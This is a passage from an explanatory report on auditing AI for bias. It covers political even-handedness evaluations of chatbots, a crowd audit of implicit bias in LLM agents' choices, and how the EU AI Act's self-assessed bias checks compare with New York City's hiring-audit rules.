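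Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* reports a kappa of 0.55, which it calls moderate.

The graders differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one response only remarked that the issue was complex, while Claude marked such pairs as uneven. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on whether an evasive response counts as helpful.

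Anthropic describes the AI graders as more consistent than human graders because humans agreed with each other on only 85% of pairs in a similar test. But graders that share a slant will also be consistent. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) adds that combining human ratings into a single label can make AI judges look as good as people when the people disagree. In a fairer comparison, humans did better overall than the AI judges on all three benchmarks.

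### When equal treatment and accuracy conflict

Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot what research supports the view that human activity has caused most of the global warming since 1950, then asks the same about natural causes. The evidence for human causes is overwhelming. The table shows how three imaginary chatbots might respond.

| Chatbot | Answer about human causes | Answer about natural causes | Equal treatment? | Accurate and informative? |
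|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Describes many strong studies | Presents a few discredited papers as an equally strong body of research | Yes | No |
| B | Describes many strong studies | Describes the few papers and explains why the evidence contradicts them | No | Yes |
| C | Remarks that people disagree | Remarks that people disagree | Yes | No |

A test that rewards similar depth and strength of evidence would favour A over B, while the order's truth-seeking principle would favour B. The conflict would be sharper if the auditor asked for two persuasive essays, because Anthropic's grading instructions include accuracy for explanations but not for such essays. The same conflict would arise with a false claim more popular on the left, such as that approved genetically modified foods are dangerous to eat.

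Journalists call A's fault "false balance". *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines it as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) counts it as bias towards the fringe view. A chatbot could therefore pass one neutrality test and fail another with the same answer.

An auditor could avoid some of these conflicts by using different standards for different questions. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) has separate rules for factual questions, requests to argue one side and questions about what society should do, and it penalises false equivalence. *NewsBench* (2026) trains its AI judges on about 300 answers that experts have marked against editorial rules. Neither project claims to have the only or best definition of neutrality. Stray and colleagues avoid factual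 disputes by asking, for example, whether people favour carbon taxes rather than whether the climate is changing.

Many political questions mix facts and values, though. Whether to keep the death penalty depends partly on whether it deters murder and partly on what justice requires. Someone has to decide which parts of an answer to check for accuracy and which for balance. Hall, whose survey relied on public perceptions, acknowledges that people may see a correct answer as biased.

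### A crowd audit of AI agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks for users, make choices that an auditor can count. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for bias in agents' everyday choices and asked the public which cases mattered.

The researchers had GPT-5.4 play characters who differed in race, gender identity or political ideology, with 20 characters in each group. Each character chose between two reasonable actions, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. The researchers measured each disparity by subtracting the lowest group's rate from the highest. In one case, 25% of very conservative characters completed the census online, compared with 100% of every other ideological group, a gap of 75 percentage points.

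The researchers found 506 cases with a statistically significant gap. That count does not measure how common such bias is, because they searched for it and rewrote scenarios that had not produced a gap. Two other models showed differences in the same general direction in more than 90% of the cases the researchers retested.

Next, 500 Americans compared pairs drawn from 306 of the cases, making 8,010 choices in total about which one more urgently needed a bias review. The size of the gap predicted their priorities only for political ideology, and only weakly. The correlation was 0.26, so size explained about 7% of the variation. For race and gender identity, the correlations were 0.04 and 0.06. People gave more weight to cases with higher stakes and to those in which every member of a group made the same choice.

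All the gaps were large enough to be statistically significant with only 20 characters per group, so the study can't show whether people would care about the difference between a large gap and a tiny one. Still, an auditor who ranked these cases by gap size would have produced a very different list from the public's.

The public's list is also an unreliable standard. When different people saw the same pair, they agreed only 52.9% of the time, barely more than chance. Some accepted disparities that matched their stereotypes. In one scenario, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off a siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women look fearful, while another thought it was realistic.

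### Whether neutrality is harder to define than fair hiring

As with hiring audits, the result of some neutrality tests depends on the measure the auditor chooses. If a chatbot refuses conservative requests more often than liberal ones, the gap may look small when the auditor compares how often it helps each group and large when the auditor compares how often it refuses. The same can happen with a hiring tool's selection and rejection rates. A contract could prevent this dispute by specifying the measure and the largest acceptable gap.

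Neutrality in a chatbot's answers is harder to judge than fairness in hiring. Statistical measures of fairness can conflict in hiring too, but an employer can at least collect evidence about who is able to do the job. No later evidence can show which answer to a question about abortion is neutral. Approval from both sides is a reasonable substitute on questions of value, but it changes with public opinion and can't establish a fact. The federal rules also leave the judgment to agencies whose leaders belong to one side of many of these disputes, so a new administration could reach the opposite verdict on the same answers under the same contract.

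Agencies could avoid much of this by requiring less. A contract could require a chatbot to help people of different views equally often and to get checkable facts right, and require the vendor to publish the test questions and grading instructions. Officials could enforce those terms without deciding what a neutral answer about abortion would be.

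## The European Union's AI Act: bias checks before sale

The European Union's AI Act deals with bias before a product goes on sale. As European law already does for lifts and toys, it makes the manufacturer first show that the product meets legal requirements. The act does not require annual audits or the publication of selection rates. It became law in August 2024, but its duties for hiring software will not begin until December 2, 2027.

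### Which systems the act covers

The act's duties on bias apply to "high-risk" systems. Its list of these, Annex III, includes software for recruiting, promoting and dismissing workers, assessing creditworthiness, admitting students and deciding who gets public benefits. The list also includes software that targets job advertisements, whereas New York's law leaves out tools that decide who hears about a job.

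A vendor, which the act calls a provider, can decide that its product is not high-risk even though its use is on the act's high-risk list, for example because the product only does a narrow procedural task such as converting résumés into a standard format. This exemption does not cover software that profiles people, so tools that score candidates should rarely qualify.

A vendor that claims an exemption has to write down its reasons before it sells the product, give them to the authorities on request and register the product in an EU database. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, removed the summary of reasons from the database entry, but vendors still have to name the exemption. They therefore leave more of a record than a New York employer that privately decides the law doesn't apply, so null compliance should be a smaller problem in Europe.

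### What vendors and deployers must do about bias

Vendors must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also be "sufficiently representative" of the people the system will assess, a phrase that appears in Davenport's slides, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*. European discrimination law covers indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact. But *Applied and Filtered* points out that neither EU nor Spanish law has a numerical threshold like the four-fifths rule.

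The vendor's technical documentation must include dated, signed test reports and the measures the vendor used to look for discriminatory effects. After the sale, the vendor must monitor the system and report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

Deployers must follow the vendor's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system and tell applicants that they are using it. Public bodies and lenders, among others, must also assess the system's impact on fundamental rights, but most private employers don't have to. *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* describes a questionnaire meant to make the assessment easier.

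### Conformity assessment, step by step

Conformity assessment is the procedure by which a vendor shows that its product meets the act's requirements. For hiring software, it works as follows:

1. The vendor checks that its quality management system, meaning its procedures for design, testing, data and monitoring, meets the act's requirements.
2. It examines its own technical documentation and decides whether the product meets each requirement, including those on bias.
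3. It checks that its design process and monitoring plan match the documentation.
4. It signs a declaration of conformity, keeps it for ten years and puts the CE mark on the product.
5. It registers the product in the EU database.
6. It repeats the assessment if it substantially modifies the product.

No outsider takes part in any of these steps. The same is true for software used in credit, education and public benefits. In Annex III, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can require an outside assessor, called a notified body, and even their vendors can assess themselves if they apply official European standards in full. AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, follows the rules for that product, which often involve a notified body. The Commission can extend outside assessment to other Annex III systems without a new law.

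Self-assessment is a first-party audit, so it has the weaknesses of New York's audits and also lacks an independent auditor. The main deterrent is the fine for breaking the act's rules on high-risk systems, which can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. That is far more than New York's fines, but it deters only vendors that think an official might check their work.

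### The missing measure of fairness

The act requires vendors to look for bias but does not set a measure of fairness or a threshold, leaving those details to European standards. In May 2023 the Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards, according to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Companies don't have to follow them, but once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the requirements the standard covers.

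By December 2026, the Commission had cited only one standard for the act, *EN 18286* on quality management. The citation appeared in the EU's Official Journal in October, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported. The standard had not won enough approval from national standards bodies when they first considered it, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026).

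The standard on bias, *prEN 18283*, is still a draft. Work began in November 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a project page from DIN, the German standards body, and public comment opened in October 2026. The quality management standard took about a year to go from public comment to citation. At the same pace, the bias standard would be cited around October 2027, about two months before the duties begin.

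To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards could skip the final vote if the consultation went well. Comments from the consultation would then go into the next version. If the bias standard takes this route, people who object to the current draft may have to wait for a revision.

### What the draft on bias prescribes

The draft accepts that a system cannot satisfy every measure of fairness at once, as Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, explains. A vendor has to:

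- identify the groups at risk, starting from the grounds in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which include age and disability as well as sex and race
- choose a measure for each risk and justify the choice
- decide how large an error it will tolerate before it runs any tests
- record all this in a "bias profile" in the technical documentation

The vendor's choice of measure can decide the result. In the earlier hiring example, a tool selected 70% of the qualified applicants from each group, but its impact ratio was 0.6. A vendor that chose to compare selection rates among qualified applicants could report no gap. It would have to defend that choice to an official who asked, but it would not have to calculate the impact ratio.

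The draft also changes the starting assumption. The tests must show that a system is acceptable, whereas an ordinary significance test presumes there is no difference until the data show one. One way to do this is to calculate the largest gap that the data can't rule out, and compare it with the vendor's tolerance:

$$\text{largest plausible gap} = (s_1 - s_2) + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)}{n_1}+\frac{s_2(1-s_2)}{n_2}}$$

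As before, *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the selection rates and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants. If the true gap were larger than this, a measured gap as small as the observed one would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. The table uses invented figures and a tolerance of 10 percentage points.

| Applicants in each group | Men selected | Women selected | z | Largest plausible gap | Shown to be acceptable? |
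|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 47 | 0.42 | 14.6 points | No |
| 1,000 | 500 | 470 | 1.34 | 6.7 points | Yes |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4,700 | 4.24 | 4.2 points | Yes |

With 100 applicants in each group, an ordinary test shows no significant difference, but under the draft's approach the vendor would need more data before it could claim the tool was acceptable. This improves on New York's rules, where a small sample can produce a reassuring result.

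The weak point is the tolerance, because the vendor sets it. With a tolerance of 15 points, the tool would pass in the first row too. A vendor that has to fix the figure in advance can't raise it to 15 after seeing a result of 14.6, but it can still choose 15 at the start. A related draft on risk management has the same weakness, because it requires vendors to set criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

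Vendors must test their data and the system's output, but the draft only recommends testing real-world outcomes. For a tool that scores applicants, the scores are the output, and the interviews an employer offers are the real-world outcome. The required tests could therefore miss a gap between groups that appears only at one employer's cutoff score.

### Who writes the standards

*Bias baked in* (2025), a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, found that the AI standards bodies were "heavily skewed towards the tech industry". *Standardised bias?* questions whether standards bodies can handle bias at all, on grounds of feasibility, legitimacy and fundamental rights. A committee of engineers can sensibly decide how to document a dataset, but it is a political question how much disadvantage a group should have to accept.

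The draft mostly leaves each vendor to decide what counts as fair, so neither industry committees nor any public body makes that decision.

An NGO complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that the process for developing EU standards for AI was not transparent, inclusive or accountable enough. The Ombudsman closed the inquiry in November 2026 without finding maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps to address the problem. The Ombudsman still asked the Commission for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

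### The 2026 delay

The duties for Annex III systems were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but the amending law postponed them by 16 months. The duties for AI in regulated products now begin on August 2, 2028. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the act's text.

The European Union gave two main reasons for the delay in the amending law. The first was that the standards, the national authorities and the arrangements for assessing products were all late. The second was that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs by more than was justified, and countries might have interpreted the rules differently.

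*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that civil society groups had pressed EU leaders to enforce the act in full. Delay is harder to justify for bias checks than for some of the act's other duties, because vendors can compare selection rates without a European standard, as New York's auditors have done since 2023. But without authorities in place, few vendors would have had to show their results to anyone. The National Law Review warns companies against treating the delay as a general pause.

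The exemption for existing systems may matter more than the 16-month delay. The act will not apply to a system on the market before December 2, 2027, unless its design changes significantly after that. The cutoff applies to the vendor's first sale of that type and model, so a vendor that sells one copy on December 1 can keep selling the same product to new customers without meeting the duties. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2, 2030, which could apply to software like that used by Barcelona's employment agency.

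Most hiring software changes often, so many vendors will eventually lose this protection. But the clause gives them a reason to put off major redesigns, including ones that would reduce bias.

### Testing for bias with sensitive data

European data protection law generally forbids companies from processing data on race, religion, health or sexual orientation, data that many bias tests need. Data on sex and age do not have this special protection, so vendors can test for sex and age bias more easily.

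The original act let vendors of high-risk systems use sensitive data to find and correct bias. The amending law moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to other AI systems, because bias can also come from how a deployer uses a system. The permission already applies, so vendors can test before their duties begin. They may use the data only if strictly necessary, and they must:

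- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work
- limit reuse of the data and protect it, for example by replacing names with codes
- restrict and record who has access
- keep it from other parties
- delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends
- record why they needed it

These safeguards protect applicants but make some useful tests harder. Read literally, the ban on sharing stops an employer from giving applicants' ethnicity to the vendor, so the vendor could not combine many small employers' records the way New York's pooled audits do. It is also unclear whether an outside auditor working under contract counts as another party. Once the vendor has deleted the data, an official who reads the test report can't repeat the calculation.

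The permission also doesn't create any data, and Article 4a doesn't require deployers to ask applicants for it or to run a test. Standards may not help soon. Davenport's slides describe the original clause on sensitive data as "not being standardised currently".

### Who will enforce the act

Each member state had to name its authorities by August 2, 2025. Some did so late, and the amending law still cited the delay almost a year later. Italy gave the work to two existing agencies, and Ireland divided it among 15 existing bodies.

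No EU-wide total for these authorities' staff or budgets appears to be public. Member states must report to the Commission on their authorities' resources every two years, but the act doesn't require anyone to publish the reports. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether a typical authority has two people or 50 to check hiring software, credit scoring and the other uses on the list.

The number of designated notified bodies is also unclear. The amending law lets bodies already approved under product safety laws assess AI in those products for 18 months before they need a separate designation, which suggests that the EU expected a shortage. More notified bodies would make little difference to hiring or credit software, because vendors assess it themselves. For that software, the authorities that inspect products already on sale matter more.

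The Commission's AI Office will directly supervise some systems, including most whose vendor also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and AI built into very large online platforms. It can fine companies that ignore its orders up to 5% of their average daily turnover for each day of delay. A start-up that builds a hiring tool on another company's model will normally answer to a national authority.

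### The European and New York systems compared

Sharma and Molamohammadi note that New York puts all the duties on employers, while the EU puts most of them on vendors. The European column is based on the assumption that the bias standard keeps its current form.

| | New York City | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests a hiring tool | An independent auditor | The vendor |
| When | Every year | Before sale and after major changes, with monitoring in between |
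| Measure | Selection or scoring rates | The vendor's choice, with reasons |
| Groups | Sex and race | Any group at risk, including by age or disability |
| Who sees the results | Anyone who finds the web page | The vendor and the authorities |
| Who can act | The city's enforcement department | National authorities or the AI Office |

The AI Act makes the company that can change the software responsible for testing it, although that company can't know how each employer will use it. European officials can demand the documentation and order a product off the market, while New York's department can only fine an employer for breaking the audit rules.

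Rejected applicants have less access to information about bias in Europe. They can complain to an authority and ask the deployer to explain the system's role in a decision, but they have no right to see the bias profile. The public database will contain the instructions for most high-risk systems. The instructions must describe performance for particular groups "when appropriate", which a vendor could reasonably read as optional.

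The bodies that enforce discrimination law have better access. They can request a vendor's documentation through the authority that supervises the product and, if that isn't enough, ask for a test of the system. But they need a reason to look. Napolitano gives the example of Facebook, whose software showed advertisements for preschool teaching jobs in France to women 93% of the time and advertisements for mechanic jobs to women 6%. The campaign group Global Witness discovered this by investigating the platform from outside. Equality bodies in the Netherlands and France then found the practice discriminatory, a conclusion that Meta, Facebook's owner, rejects.

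Under the act, Global Witness would still have had to do its own tests. The EU could make such cases easier to find by adding each product's fairness measure, tolerance and test result to the database, none of which would reveal anyone's personal data.
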